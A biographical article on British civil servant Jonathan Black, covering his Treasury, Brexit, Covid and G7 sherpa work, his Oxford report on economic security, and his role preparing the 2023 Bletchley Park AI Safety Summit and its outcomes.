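# Jonathan Black: British civil servant, G7 and G20 sherpa, and Prime Minister's Representative for the 2023 AI Safety Summit

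## From the Treasury to G7 sherpa, 2005 to 2022

Jonathan Black spent more than twenty years in the British civil service, mostly at the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of the government. From September 2019 he was the Prime Minister's sherpa, the official who negotiates for a head of government before and during summits of the G7 and G20, the two main groups of large economies. In 2023 he and the technology investor Matt Clifford prepared the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. He now holds fellowships at Columbia University and at Ditchley, a British foundation that convenes policy discussions. He also advises businesses and investors on geopolitics and AI, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Jonathan Black*.

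A private secretary in Whitehall is a policy official who works in a minister's office, decides which papers the minister sees, listens to the meetings and tells the department what the minister wants. A Deputy National Security Adviser is one of several senior Cabinet Office officials under the National Security Adviser, the Prime Minister's chief official adviser on security. Each deputy covers a field, and Black's was international economics. The title "sherpa" comes from the Himalayan people who guide climbers to summits.

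In each of these posts, the official prepares, brokers and records policy decisions that ministers make. It is therefore hard to find out what would have gone differently without Black, though fairly easy to find out what he worked on.

### How a sherpa gets to an agreed text

The G7 consists of the US, Japan, Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Canada, and the EU also takes part. It has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. A summit normally produces a communiqué, a political statement that is not legally binding but that every leader has to accept. The presidency rotates each year, and the host's sherpa has to turn the host's wishes into a communiqué.

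The host leader starts by naming a few themes for the agenda, and the leader's sherpa asks the other sherpas which ones their leaders would support, accept in a weaker form or refuse. Ministerial meetings and working groups then develop the commitments, while the sherpas do most of the negotiating for the leaders' summit, according to the Global Summitry Project's *G7 Overview*. Deputies for foreign affairs and finance ("sous-sherpas") and the foreign ministries' political directors help the sherpas.

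Peter Boehm, who was Canada's sherpa for six G7 summits, described the preparations for the 2025 Kananaskis summit to Van Dusen (2025), in *Policy Q&A*, about two weeks before it began. He said the sherpas had met a few times to fill in the agenda, the foreign and finance ministers had held their meetings, and the leaders' advance teams had come and gone. Most of the work left at that stage is on wording.

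Disputes over wording can still prevent an agreement, because sherpas can commit their governments only as far as their authority allows. In a later *Policy Q&A* with Van Dusen, Boehm recalled that the American team at the 2018 summit in Charlevoix lacked high-level sign-off on some themes. One of them, the "rules-based international order", almost prevented a communiqué. As Boehm recounts in Global News, the sherpas agreed with Prime Minister Justin Trudeau to try for a negotiated text. In case that failed, the Canadians kept in reserve a chair's statement, which a host can issue without everyone's consent. Leaders and sherpas worked through the night and reached a communiqué, with an open split on climate change. Then Donald Trump, who had left early, attacked Trudeau on Twitter from his plane, and the agreement collapsed.

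Boehm (2019) thinks that what leaders value most at summits is frank, unscripted conversation among themselves. If he is right, part of the reason for a sherpa to settle most of the communiqué in advance is to leave the leaders time to talk.

A host country's sherpa also has to think about running the event. For Britain's next presidencies, the G20 in 2027 and the G7 in 2028, the Government Recruitment Service's *G7 & G20 Director of Operations* (2025) describes a taskforce with one strand for policy and another for operations such as security, venues and budget. Its operations director advises the Prime Minister's sherpa and works with the Foreign Office's protocol team. The 2021 arrangements may have differed, but the notice gives a fair idea of how much of a presidency is logistics.

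### Treasury, Brexit and the pandemic

The Blavatnik School of Government, the Oxford school where Black later held a fellowship, lists him as private secretary in 2005–2007 to Gordon Brown and Alistair Darling, who succeeded Brown as Chancellor in June 2007. In 2008 Black was Britain's alternate director, or stand-in board member, at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, which governments founded to finance the former communist economies of Europe. He then ran the Treasury's budget strategy and tax team for about three years, in the aftermath of the financial crisis.

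HM Treasury announced on 30 June 2011 that Black, then 33, would become its head of communications and the official spokesperson of the Chancellor, George Osborne (*Treasury communications*, 2011). He held the job until 2014. By the end of that year he was the Treasury's director for Europe, and Britain nominated him to the board of the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, whose governors approved him on 8 January 2015. He sat on the board until 2017 while remaining at the Treasury. By the time Britain began negotiating its exit from the EU, he had worked on budgets, dealt with the press and served in an EU institution.

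Black's biographies make their largest claims about his Brexit post but give the least detail about it. Olly Robbins, Theresa May's chief official on Brexit, had begun in a small Cabinet Office unit under David Cameron. Jill Rutter of the Institute for Government recounts that May moved him and his team into a new Department for Exiting the European Union in 2016. Robbins returned to the Cabinet Office in September 2017 to lead the talks, in what became the Europe Unit, and Black joined him there. The Blavatnik School calls Black deputy head of the unit and "one of the UK's principal Brexit negotiators" in 2017–2019. But Black (2025), in *Witness Statement of Jonathan Black*, a signed statement to the public inquiry into the pandemic, says he arrived in January 2018, first as a director and then as acting director general.

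The split between a Brexit department with its own Secretary of State and a negotiating team close to the Prime Minister caused friction. Raoul Ruparel, who had advised May on Europe, defended the separate department in evidence to the UK Parliament. He said it gave outsiders a focal point for engagement, which he thought a central Cabinet Office unit would find much harder to provide. By October 2018, the anonymous attacks on Robbins had become bad enough that the acting Cabinet Secretary, Mark Sedwill, said publicly that those responsible "should be ashamed of themselves". PoliticsHome reported his remarks in *Civil service chief slams 'sniping' against Brexit negotiator Olly Robbins*.

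Black confirmed to Civil Service World, a trade magazine, that he had worked on the EU negotiations with Robbins. Neither that interview nor the official biographies link him to a particular chapter of the withdrawal agreement. He left the unit in June 2019, so he worked on the deal that May reached and Parliament rejected, not on Boris Johnson's renegotiation that autumn.

In June 2019 he became a director general in the Cabinet Secretariat, the group of officials who service the Cabinet and its committees, and in September he also became sherpa. Black told the inquiry that Covid took almost all his time from March into May 2020.

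His first task was to run the secretariat of a ministerial group on the economic and business response. The Chancellor chaired the group, which met nine times from 16 March. Black set agendas, commissioned papers, took minutes and had a tracker built to show ministers how each support measure was going. When the inquiry asked about his role in overseeing the furlough scheme and the business loans, he replied that he had not overseen them and that the Treasury and other departments had designed and delivered them.

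Black's second, larger task was to lead the project that produced the roadmap out of the first lockdown, which the government published on 10 May 2020. The roadmap had to reopen the economy by sector and by activity, slowly enough to control the virus but fast enough to avoid needless economic and social harm. Of the government documents from before 2021, it is the one most clearly connected to him personally, though ministers made the choices in it and many departments contributed.

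That April he also drew up a proposal for an "observatory" to pull together economic, domestic and international data on the pandemic. He had raised the underlying idea in January 2020, when he told colleagues that the method of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses secret intelligence for ministers, could work in other areas of policy. When a new Covid Taskforce in the Cabinet Office took over in May, he went back to the G7.

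### The 2021 presidency

On 23 September 2020 Black discussed Britain's plans in *Looking ahead to the UK's G7 Presidency with Jonathan Black*, a webinar for members of WIG, a body that links government and business. Johnson set the aims for the presidency. In the UK Government's *UK to host G7 Summit in Cornwall*, he promised to unite the leading democracies in recovering from the pandemic and making the future "fairer, greener and more prosperous". He also wanted closer cooperation among technologically advanced democracies, and invited Australia, India and South Korea as guests. South Africa joined later.

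Preparations then went much as Boehm describes. Seven ministerial tracks handled the detail, as the UK Government's *G7 UK 2021* (2021) explains, and officials, ministers and outside groups held more than 80 meetings over the year. The leaders met at Carbis Bay in Cornwall on 11–13 June, their first in-person summit in almost two years.

They agreed on a great deal. The UK Government's *The 2021 UK G7 Presidency Report* (2021) lists, among other things:

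- vaccines: one billion doses for other countries by mid-2022, and a plan to cut the time for developing new vaccines from 300 days to 100
- climate: net zero emissions by 2050 at the latest, and an end to new direct government support for unabated coal power abroad by the end of 2021
- tax: a global minimum corporation tax of 15 per cent
- development: at least $2.75 billion for girls' education, and a common approach to infrastructure in poorer countries

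The government assessed its own G7 presidency favourably, but that assessment needs some checking. It wrote that the G7 "will have donated" 770 million vaccine doses by the end of 2021, but that count includes doses still being allocated and delivered.

Black was responsible for the agenda, the sherpas' meetings and the negotiation of the communiqué, and in that sense he worked on the whole text. But sherpas bargain in private and a communiqué doesn't name its drafters, so nobody outside can attribute a given sentence to him. Several of the main items clearly originated elsewhere. Finance ministers negotiated the minimum tax separately, and the OECD, the economic organisation of mostly rich countries, coordinated the wider deal among 137 countries and territories.

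Infrastructure is a good example because both halves of the work are visible. The leaders discussed China themselves. In the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official After G7 Plenary Session* (2021), an American official, working without full notes, recalled Angela Merkel, Emmanuel Macron, Yoshihide Suga and Joe Biden talking about how to turn shared democratic values into concrete action. Yet the communiqué contained few details of the resulting plan. According to *The G7's New Global Infrastructure Initiative*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the fuller version came in an American fact sheet, under the American name "Build Back Better World". Black then explained the initiative in public with his US counterpart, Daleep Singh, at an event that CSIS recorded as *G7 Sherpas Discuss Build Back Better World*. It looks as though the US devised the initiative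 and Britain, as chair, helped by accommodating it in the negotiations.

The Panel on Economic Resilience is closest to Black's later interests. When Sedwill announced in mid-2020 that he would leave as Cabinet Secretary, the government said he would lead a G7 panel on "Global Economic Security", as PoliticsHome's *New appointments this week in UK politics* records. By the time the panel reported, "resilience" had replaced "security" in its name. It had one member from each G7 country and one from the EU, mostly economists and former officials, including Mariana Mazzucato for Italy and Thomas Philippon for France.

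The G7 Panel on Economic Resilience gave the leaders its first recommendations at Carbis Bay and issued its final report, *Global Economic Resilience*, in October 2021. The report's central proposal was a "Cornwall Consensus" to replace the market-centred Washington Consensus, with governments working together to spot risks, respond to economic coercion and keep critical goods flowing. For example, the panel wanted the G7 to map stocks and flows of semiconductors and critical minerals and to rehearse supply crises. A UK-based secretariat helped draft the report, but the panel was independent and its conclusions did not bind any government. The panel was also blunter than its hosts, complaining that the G7 had delivered only some of the vaccines it had promised.

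Black did not run COP26, the UN climate conference that Britain hosted in Glasgow that November. The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia writes that he "led the UK's Presidency of the G7 in 2021 alongside its Presidency of ...", which a reader could take to mean that he ran both. But COP26 had its own President-Designate, Alok Sharma, and a separate unit in the Cabinet Office, whose chief executive was Peter Hill. Both men gave evidence on the conference to a House of Commons (2021) committee that May, with two of their colleagues. The work of the G7 and COP26 did overlap on coal. The government argued that the G7's coal pledge laid the foundation for the coal deal in Glasgow, and a G7 pledge on coal is the kind of text that a sherpa negotiates.

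### When he was sherpa

Sources disagree on when he was sherpa and Deputy National Security Adviser. The Blavatnik School gives 2019–2022, and Columbia gives 2019–2025. Civil Service World, after interviewing him, placed the sherpa post after his Covid work.

Black became sherpa in September 2019, according to his statement to the inquiry, and he was already in post at the time of the WIG webinar, well before the G7 presidency began. He kept the title throughout the spring of 2020 and returned to the work in May, which the magazine probably condensed. He seems to have become deputy adviser after 2019, since he describes that title as a later step in a planned change to his role ahead of the presidency.

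One paragraph of Black's statement gives January 2025 as the end of his time as sherpa, although he was on special leave for all of 2023. The UK Government's *Sir Tim Barrow GCMG LVO MBE* names Barrow, National Security Adviser from September 2022 to November 2024, as the G7 and G20 sherpa. Black therefore cannot have held the role continuously from 2019 to 2025. It is unclear whether he resumed it after his leave, because he describes his return in February 2024 only as a return to the deputy adviser's post.

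His first stint ran to the end of 2022, a year when the G7 also had to coordinate its response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. His leave had begun by 11 January 2023, when Dunton (2023) reported his move to Oxford in *Heywood Foundation names latest fellow*.

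## The Oxford fellowship and his ideas on economic security, 2023 to January 2024

The Heywood Fellowship gives a senior British civil servant time away from Whitehall to study a problem of government. It commemorates Jeremy Heywood, Cabinet Secretary from 2012 to 2018. According to the Blavatnik School of Government, only permanent secretaries and directors general, the top two ranks, can hold it. The idea came from Heywood's own career. His widow told Civil Service World that he was "pretty burnt out" after helping the Treasury through Black Wednesday, the sterling crisis of 1992, and that his permanent secretary arranged a short management course for him at Harvard. The first fellow was Robbins, Black's chief in the Brexit talks.

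Fellows take special leave, give a public speech and write a report, which can stay confidential, though Black published his. The school expected him to be away for nine months, but the research ran throughout 2023, and he spent part of the year preparing the AI Safety Summit. Three people worked with him: Jack Connolly, until recently the government's deputy director for sanctions and economic security; Amina Adjerid, a civil servant from the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence; and Tom Kelsey, a historian of post-war industrial strategy.

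Economic security means protecting a country from harm done through trade, investment, technology or supply chains. Black asked how officials should make policy when a decision affects both security and prosperity, such as whether to let a foreign company buy a British chip maker. He left aside what the policy should be, as is natural for a civil servant who expects to go back to advising ministers. As a result, he wrote little in his published work about which investments to block or how much trade to give up.

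### The lecture on sanctions against Russia

On 26 September 2023 Black lectured in Oxford on economic statecraft, the use of economic measures such as sanctions and export controls for foreign policy and security. The Blavatnik School of Government (2023) noted in its invitation that few senior figures in the Western economic response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine had spoken publicly. Black had coordinated the British part of that response in 2022, so his text, *The future of economic statecraft* (Blavatnik School of Government), is both a first-hand account and an official's assessment of his own work.

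Officials had prepared sanctions for the day of the invasion, but ministers soon wanted to go further, and there was no modern precedent for sanctioning so large an economy. From then on, officials devised policy as they went. A group under the National Security Council, the ministerial committee on security, brought together officials from departments, intelligence agencies and enforcement bodies. The Cabinet Office coordinated them, while the Foreign Office and the Treasury led on policy. Ministers decided on sanctions, along with military and humanitarian aid, in the Council or, at the start, in the COBR emergency committee.

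The G7 sherpas, who normally met about once a quarter, met weekly for much of 2022 and sometimes more often. They coordinated each wave of sanctions, and each government then wrote its own detailed rules under its own sanctions law. Black had not seen such close coordination of economic action since the financial crisis.

He singled out two innovations that few people would have thought possible before the invasion. Within days, the allies froze the Russian central bank's reserves abroad. They later introduced an oil price cap, which lets Western companies ship and insure Russian oil only if it sells at or below a set price. The cap was meant to reduce Russia's income while keeping its oil on the world market, because a sudden shortage would have hurt poorer importers most. Black said concern for these countries had significantly limited how far the allies went, and he thought this was right.

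Black said the main constraint on Britain was how much its own systems could absorb. Parliament passed emergency legislation to list sanctions targets faster, and by the time of the lecture Britain had listed more than 1,600 people and organisations. He said British imports from Russia had fallen by over 99 per cent and exports to Russia by over 75 per cent.

Those percentages cover only Britain's direct trade, and goods can travel by other routes. Black compared enforcement to whack-a-mole. In the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), the MP Monica Harding said British exports to markets such as Kyrgyzstan, a suspected route into Russia, had risen by around 300 per cent.

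Black thought it was too early to judge the sanctions as a whole and separated them by purpose. Financial measures were meant to cause a short-term shock, which Russia softened with stimulus. Sanctions on individuals were meant to put pressure on the elite, trade controls to wear down the economy and the army over time, and energy measures to cut revenue. He cited a fall of nearly 50 per cent in Russian energy revenues between the first half of 2022 and the first half of 2023. But energy prices had been exceptionally high in early 2022, so some of that fall would probably have happened without sanctions.

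He said the cumulative effect of sanctions might be only "at the margin", in circumstances where the margin might matter. He wanted people to compare sanctions with the other options in 2022, doing nothing or fighting Russia directly. He also left open whether harsher measures at the start might have shortened the war and cost less in total. That seems to me the hardest question in the lecture, and he offered no way to answer it.

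For the next crisis, he advised governments to:

- write a doctrine that sets out when and how they would use economic tools, as Daleep Singh, his former American counterpart, had also proposed
- keep a permanent staff who can analyse, enforce and stress-test sanctions
- work out in advance how to share information with the businesses that have to apply them
- combine action against an aggressor with financial help for the countries that suffer from the side effects

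The fourth point came partly from his experience as sherpa at the 2022 G20 summit in Bali, where he found countries worried about Russia's conduct but also wary of the economic measures that all sides were using. Even together, the G7 and its partners made up only about half of the world economy.

### The Crossroads of Geopolitics

Black, Connolly and colleagues published the fellowship's final report, *The Crossroads of Geopolitics*, in January 2024. The report starts from the observation that today's rival great powers, unusually, trade heavily with each other. Trade between the US and the Soviet Union was about 1 per cent of their total trade in the 1970s, while the share for the US and China is now over 12 per cent. Governments therefore have more ways to apply economic pressure, and more to lose when they or their rivals do so.

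The paper argues that Whitehall is badly organised for this because economic and security officials have separate careers and often cannot see each other's information. Economists also weigh costs against benefits while security officials assess threats, and there is no agreed way to combine the results.

More surprisingly for a team led by a Deputy National Security Adviser, they conclude that the system is probably biased towards security when it handles specific cases. Security risks tend to be clearer and more immediate than missed economic opportunities. The government holds nearly all the secret intelligence, while economic knowledge is scattered across the market. And because security has the more formal committees, disputed cases in areas such as foreign investment and telecoms go to them.

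The team did not think any single reform would fix this. Their 15 recommendations cover six areas:

- systems: a public "playbook" for making economic security policy, and a handbook for economic statecraft
- people: a cadre of officials with experience of both economics and security
- information: fewer barriers to sharing it, a possible joint centre for analysis, faster use of AI, and chief historians in departments
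- international: closer coordination among allies, perhaps with a more formal role for the G7 in crises
- business: regular exchange of market knowledge and security assessments, and a possible National Economic Security Centre
- structures: a stronger Cabinet Office, and perhaps a new ministerial council for long-term strategy

The handbook develops the doctrine from Black's lecture. It would list the available economic tools, explain what each is for and set out how to apply them, much as military doctrine does for armed force. Its model is Britain's *Handbook of Economic Warfare* of 1938, produced by a committee that worked for 15 years under five governments. Departments disagreed about whether to use sanctions but could agree on how to prepare them.

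I find this a good argument for being prepared, though the same history shows that preparation can guarantee little. According to the report's timeline, the committee concluded in the 1930s that it could not restrain German rearmament without seriously disrupting neutral countries or relations with the US. Once war came, German conquests and America's absence limited the blockade's effect.

The cadre would be for mid-career officials, who would get specialist training, reserved posts in key departments and secondments to companies exposed to security risks. A very senior official would champion them, and in time they would fill the leadership jobs. The paper acknowledges that this means giving less weight to general management experience and to expertise in a single field when choosing leaders.

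### The proposed Centre and the poll behind it

The National Economic Security Centre would be a "one-stop shop", mainly for companies in emerging and sensitive technologies, and would help to operate policy but not make it. For example, a small quantum computing firm that wants to take money from a foreign fund and sell equipment abroad may need investment clearance, an export licence, a sanctions check and advice on protecting its research. It has to find the right part of government for each. The Centre would give it one point of contact, combine the advice and warn it about risks in its supply chain.

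Black and his colleagues were less definite about the form. They would accept anything from better links between existing teams to a single new body. In their headline list, they ask the government to "consider" the case for a Centre, while in the box in the chapter on business they write "establish".

YouGov surveyed 600 business leaders for the fellowship. About 60 per cent said geopolitical risk was becoming more important to their decisions ("over 60%" in the report, "almost 60%" at one point in the Blavatnik School of Government's press release). Among the largest businesses, 65 per cent felt they knew how geopolitics was affecting them and 55 per cent felt they were managing the risks well. For smaller businesses, the figures were 45 and 40 per cent. Nearly two thirds of respondents wanted to exchange more information with government, and just over 55 per cent wanted more formal guidance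 and informal advice. A little over 40 per cent wanted more legislation or regulation.

Such a poll can show that many businesses feel short of information and prefer advice to new rules, but not that a Centre would help them. Businesses can also easily say yes to more information when nobody mentions the cost. Even a random sample of 600 has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the gap between large and small businesses is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

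The poll also contains some evidence against a major reorganisation. Of the businesses that had dealt with the existing regimes, over 60 per cent thought investment screening and protective security advice were effective, and over half said the same of export licensing and cyber assurance. But only 40 per cent of the sample, or about 240 businesses, had dealt with any of them. The trouble may be that companies don't know where to go, which a good website and helpline could partly solve.

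The interviews with officials give the Centre less support. In *The Heywood Fellowship Engagement Summary Report*, Adjerid (2024) writes that most of the senior civil servants did not bring up relations with business until the team asked. She also acknowledges that the interviewees came disproportionately from the team's personal networks, which makes their broad agreement with Black's diagnosis weaker evidence than it looks.

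### What he wrote about AI

The report mentions AI, which Black's lecture does not, although he was preparing the summit when he gave it. The most personal passage on the subject is in the foreword, which he signed alone. He writes that he does not claim to have become an expert through the summit, but that he had noticed governments applying AI much more to delivering policy than to designing it. He expected AI to transform how policymakers pull information together and to give departments with different views a common basis to work from.

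The joint chapters recommend that Britain aim to be the most advanced country in applying AI to policymaking, with financial incentives for developers to build tools that can digest large volumes of economic and security data. The proposed centre for joint analysis would push the adoption of these tools. The chapters' example of a promising tool is built on a framework by Anthea Roberts of the Australian National University, which sets out a decision's risks, rewards and effect on resilience, the ability to withstand shocks and adapt.

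The report takes an optimistic view of AI as a tool of government and covers little of what could go wrong. It does not discuss how officials would catch a model's errors, or how they could use such tools on secret intelligence, which is a serious gap when the purpose is to combine secret and open information.

The report also contains almost nothing on the dangers of advanced AI, which were the subject of the summit. The closest it comes is a comment on the surveys, in which AI was the only policy issue that both business leaders and civil servants saw as more about security than economics. The report describes this as a potential concern because AI will matter so much to prosperity. Since the report was about the process of policymaking, the omission doesn't show that Black thought the dangers were small.

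### Objections and later adoption

Supporters of open trade could object that a government with more staff, tools and committees for economic security will find more reasons to intervene, and the possible costs are large. Black and his colleagues cite an International Monetary Fund estimate that the fragmentation of trade could cost between 0.2 and almost 7 per cent of world output. They argue that security and prosperity can reinforce each other, and that better procedure would correct the bias towards security. That is plausible, but they declined to say how much growth a government should give up for a given reduction in risk, and better procedure can't settle that question.

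The more practical objection is that the centres would overlap with existing bodies. Officials whom Adjerid interviewed liked the idea of a joint analysis centre but asked how its remit would fit with that of the Joint Intelligence Committee, and one questioned the value of creating more process. The authors admit that the National Economic Security Centre would also be difficult, because its functions belong to several departments and agencies with different operational responsibilities. They don't estimate what either centre would cost.

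At the later 2025 hearing, Douglas Alexander, the minister for economic security, rejected bringing Whitehall's expertise together in a single centre and instead offered an Economic Security Advisory Service to give companies a clearer way into government. The government was piloting the service that September, according to Parallel Parliament's *Economic Situation* (2025), and the Department for Business and Trade's *Build a more secure business* still describes it as a trial. The service resembles the more modest proposals from Black's team, but Alexander credited conversations with business and did not mention the team's report.

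Joint analysis has a clearer link to Black, who was back in government by then and gave evidence beside Alexander. Black told the MPs that his officials were working with the intelligence assessment staff and economists to combine security assessments with cost-benefit analysis. His report had called for this method, but the work he described did not involve the new centre it had proposed.

The report had suggested, among other options, strengthening the National Security Council's sub-committee on economic security, but the Labour government that took office in July 2024 abolished it. Beyond the Vote's *Toward a new doctrine for economic security* (2026) records that in February 2026 the government also rejected a Commons committee's call for a dedicated minister and an Office of Economic Security. The government did publish guiding principles for economic security, which cover one part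 of the playbook that Black wanted. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, welcomed them in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026). Neither his statement nor the ministers' evidence in 2025 mentions a statecraft handbook or a cadre, so the government has probably not publicly adopted either.

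## Preparing and holding the AI Safety Summit, August to November 2023

In June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak promised that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety before the end of the year. On 10 August his government appointed Black and the investor Matt Clifford to prepare it, with the temporary title of Prime Minister's Representative. Black was then seven months into his Oxford fellowship.

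The UK government's announcement, *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations as new funding announced*, gave them the task of "rallying leading AI nations, companies and experts" behind a shared approach to the risks of AI, but did not divide the work between them.

Black and Clifford were probably paired because their experience was complementary. Black had spent years getting governments to agree on texts, but had no comparable background in technology. Clifford, an investor, ran Entrepreneur First, which helps people found technology companies, and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of ambitious research. He was on first-name terms with the heads of the main AI companies. He told TIME that governments have protocols for talking to each other, but until recently had none for talking to OpenAI or Anthropic.

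Black was a civil servant on leave rather than a career diplomat. Reuters called him a "former senior diplomat" in *Britain appoints tech expert, diplomat to spearhead its AI summit* (2023), a description that fits his work as sherpa.

Very little else was settled that day. The law firm Akin listed the open questions in *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023): the date, the guests, who in the government was in charge, what the summit should produce, how it would fit with allies' work, and whether civil society and China would take part. Many people doubted the summit would happen on time.

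### A narrow agenda

By 4 September the government had chosen Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, and the dates of 1 and 2 November. Black and Clifford began talks that week with other countries and some of the leading AI developers, as the UK government announced along with five objectives:

- a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and the need to act on them
- a process for further international cooperation
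- safety measures for individual organisations to take
- areas for joint research, including ways to evaluate what models can do
- examples of how safe development would allow people everywhere to benefit from AI

The summit could have covered almost any harm from AI until 25 September, when the government narrowed the scope in its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit*. "Frontier AI" meant general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, though the organisers also allowed for a few specialised systems with dangerous capabilities. The two main risks they chose were misuse, such as using a model to help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control, where an advanced system stops acting in line with human values and intentions.

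Clifford later explained the urgency to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million on training GPT-4, which it finished in the summer of 2022. He expected developers to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much. More investment had so far brought more capability, but even the developers could not predict which capabilities would appear, and by default a very broad range of people would have access to them.

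The organisers acknowledged that AI could also spread misinformation, entrench discrimination and automate jobs on a large scale, but they thought domestic policy and existing forums, such as the OECD and the G7's "Hiroshima process" on AI, could deal with these risks better. The summit's narrower focus probably had a diplomatic advantage too. Nearly all governments want to stop terrorists from getting help with a bioweapon, whereas China and the democracies would soon have disagreed about free speech in a discussion of misinformation.

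The government planned for only about 100 participants, to keep the discussion focused. To hear from others, it arranged four events with partner organisations in October:

- The Alan Turing Institute, on 11 October, discussed British strengths in AI safety and possible international collaboration.
- The British Academy, on 12 October, took up the use of AI for the public good.
- The trade association techUK, on 17 October, covered opportunities, risks and the industry's own solutions.
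- The Royal Society, on 25 October, looked for safety risks across the scientific disciplines.

All four took place after the government had published the scope, the last only a week before the summit. They could still have affected the sessions, but it was late to reconsider which risks the summit would cover. The government had consulted some people earlier, when the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, met a cross-section of civil society groups in the last days of August.

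### China and the second day

The government had first described the summit as a meeting of "like-minded countries". By late September, Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden and Foreign Secretary James Cleverly were defending the decision to invite China, as Asian Lite reported in *AI a danger for multilateralism, says Dowden* (2023).

Liz Truss wrote to Sunak, her successor, that nobody could reasonably expect China to keep to what it agreed at the summit, according to the South China Morning Post. Michael Kratsios, chief technology officer of the United States under Donald Trump, told Data Center Knowledge much the same. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, disagreed, arguing in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that global rules would be worth little without China and that excluding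 it would not slow its AI development.

Martin's argument seems stronger for a statement of principles than for security testing, and the organisers made roughly that distinction. China took part in all of the first day. On the second day, Donelan chaired a session where ministers from all 28 countries, including China, discussed a joint scientific report. Sunak chaired a smaller parallel session, where like-minded governments and AI companies discussed testing models before release.

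The government handled China's participation badly in public. It did not list China among the second day's participants and declined to explain why. China's science ministry then announced that its vice-minister, Wu Zhaohui, had attended a ministerial meeting that day, although he was missing from the official handshakes and the group photograph (The Japan Times, 2023). It looked as though China had walked out or been shut out at the last minute.

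Clifford told the MPs that neither had happened and that the organisers had always intended to hold a session without China. He said the reason was jurisdiction more than disagreement, because Chinese AI companies did not serve customers abroad and Western ones did not serve customers in China. The testing would also be intrusive and involve security agencies, so the countries taking part needed to trust each other already.

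The security argument is convincing, but the separate-markets argument is weaker. Aaron Bell, a Conservative member of the committee, pointed out that the separation might not last. The separation also applies mainly to models that a company runs on its own computers. Once a developer releases a model for anyone to download, people in other countries can use it. Clifford himself described critics of open-source models as worried about "irreversible proliferation".

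### What the summit agreed

Clifford described the results to the MPs on 8 November, six days after the summit. He said the organisers would probably have been happy in the summer just to get AI safety onto the international agenda. He then listed four more substantive outcomes.

All 28 countries attending, and the EU, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the opportunities and risks of frontier AI and the need to manage the risks together. The UK government's guest list included the US, China, India, Kenya, Rwanda and Ukraine. Clifford called the declaration the first shared statement on what frontier AI is, which had been contentious before the talks began. The declaration is broader than the September plan because it covers harm to society from the wide use of AI as well as catastrophic risks, such as AI helping a terrorist build a bioweapon.

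The government published the declaration on the first day of the summit. Data Center Knowledge wrote that this suggested countries had reached the limit of what they could agree on before the summit began. That is probably right, and sherpas usually do negotiate agreements before leaders meet.

Clifford would not discuss individual countries' positions, but he named three subjects that remained difficult. The first was whether developers should release powerful models openly. Supporters think open release provides transparency and a check on a few American companies, while opponents fear that nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once it is released. The second was whether bias and unequal economic effects count as safety issues. The third was what countries that do not build advanced models should get from those that do.

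The countries agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist. Each of the 28 governments would nominate an expert, usually an academic rather than someone with large commercial interests, and a small secretariat in Donelan's department would help draft the report. It would summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations. Clifford cautiously compared it to the work of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel. Bell worried that so many experts would take too long in such a fast-moving field. Clifford replied that Bengio had committed to finishing in time for the next summit, about six months later.

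Nine companies agreed to work with governments to test their next models for the most extreme risks before releasing them. Clifford said governments should be involved because companies lack the secret knowledge of weapons and cyber threats that some tests need, and because competition gives companies a reason to cut testing short. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no serious rival, and he doubted that it could wait that long again.

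Testers would need at least the same kind of access as the public would get. They could test a chatbot by using it, but if the developer planned to release the whole model, they would have to examine all of it. For the time being, Britain was not asking for the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone would need to run a copy. The new AI Safety Institute would do much of the British work. It grew out of a taskforce the government had set up earlier in 2023 under the investor Ian Hogarth.

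The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants in this session as the G7 members, Australia, South Korea, Singapore and the EU. Some accounts said the agreement on testing included many more countries. Tino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, attended the closed session, but his *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (2023) says that China, Brazil and India had also signed up. The government's statement lists none of these three, and Clifford confirmed that China was not part of the agreement.

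South Korea agreed to host the next summit in about six months and France another after about a year. Clifford said it might sound facetious to call this an achievement, but he thought it mattered because governments would have to come back and report on what they had done. Martin agreed that bureaucracies need deadlines, and he counted the big technology companies as bureaucracies.

The summit's agreements were not legally binding. When the Labour MP Dawn Butler asked about the declaration, Clifford said it was a public statement that created no formal obligations. The companies' promise was also voluntary, and he acknowledged that in theory they could "walk away from it tomorrow". The scientific report and the later summits also depended on governments keeping their word. By contrast, an American executive order issued days before the summit required certain companies to tell the government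 about their training runs and safety tests.

### Criticism and the organisers' replies

The most common complaint was that the summit focused on distant catastrophes and neglected the harm AI was already doing. Greg Clark, who chaired the committee that questioned Clifford, told PoliticsHome that existential risk was only one of twelve risks. In the Academy of Medical Sciences' *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), four of Britain's national academies asked for attention to both immediate effects and longer-term dangers.

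Martin supported the summit but gave the best argument for this complaint. He wrote that governments had once put too much effort into preparing for a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came, and too little into the ordinary software flaws that let criminals and hostile states steal data every day. He accepted that somebody should monitor existential risks but was concerned about how to divide limited effort.

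Clifford rejected the split between short-term and long-term risks because he expected much more powerful models within a year. He also denied that the organisers had excluded bias. Government researchers opened one roundtable by demonstrating that a model gave less ambitious advice when cues suggested the user was working class. The demonstration is good evidence against the claim that nobody discussed present harms, but the September plan had left bias mainly to other forums. Either the organisers widened the programme after the criticism, or the plan described it more narrowly than they intended.

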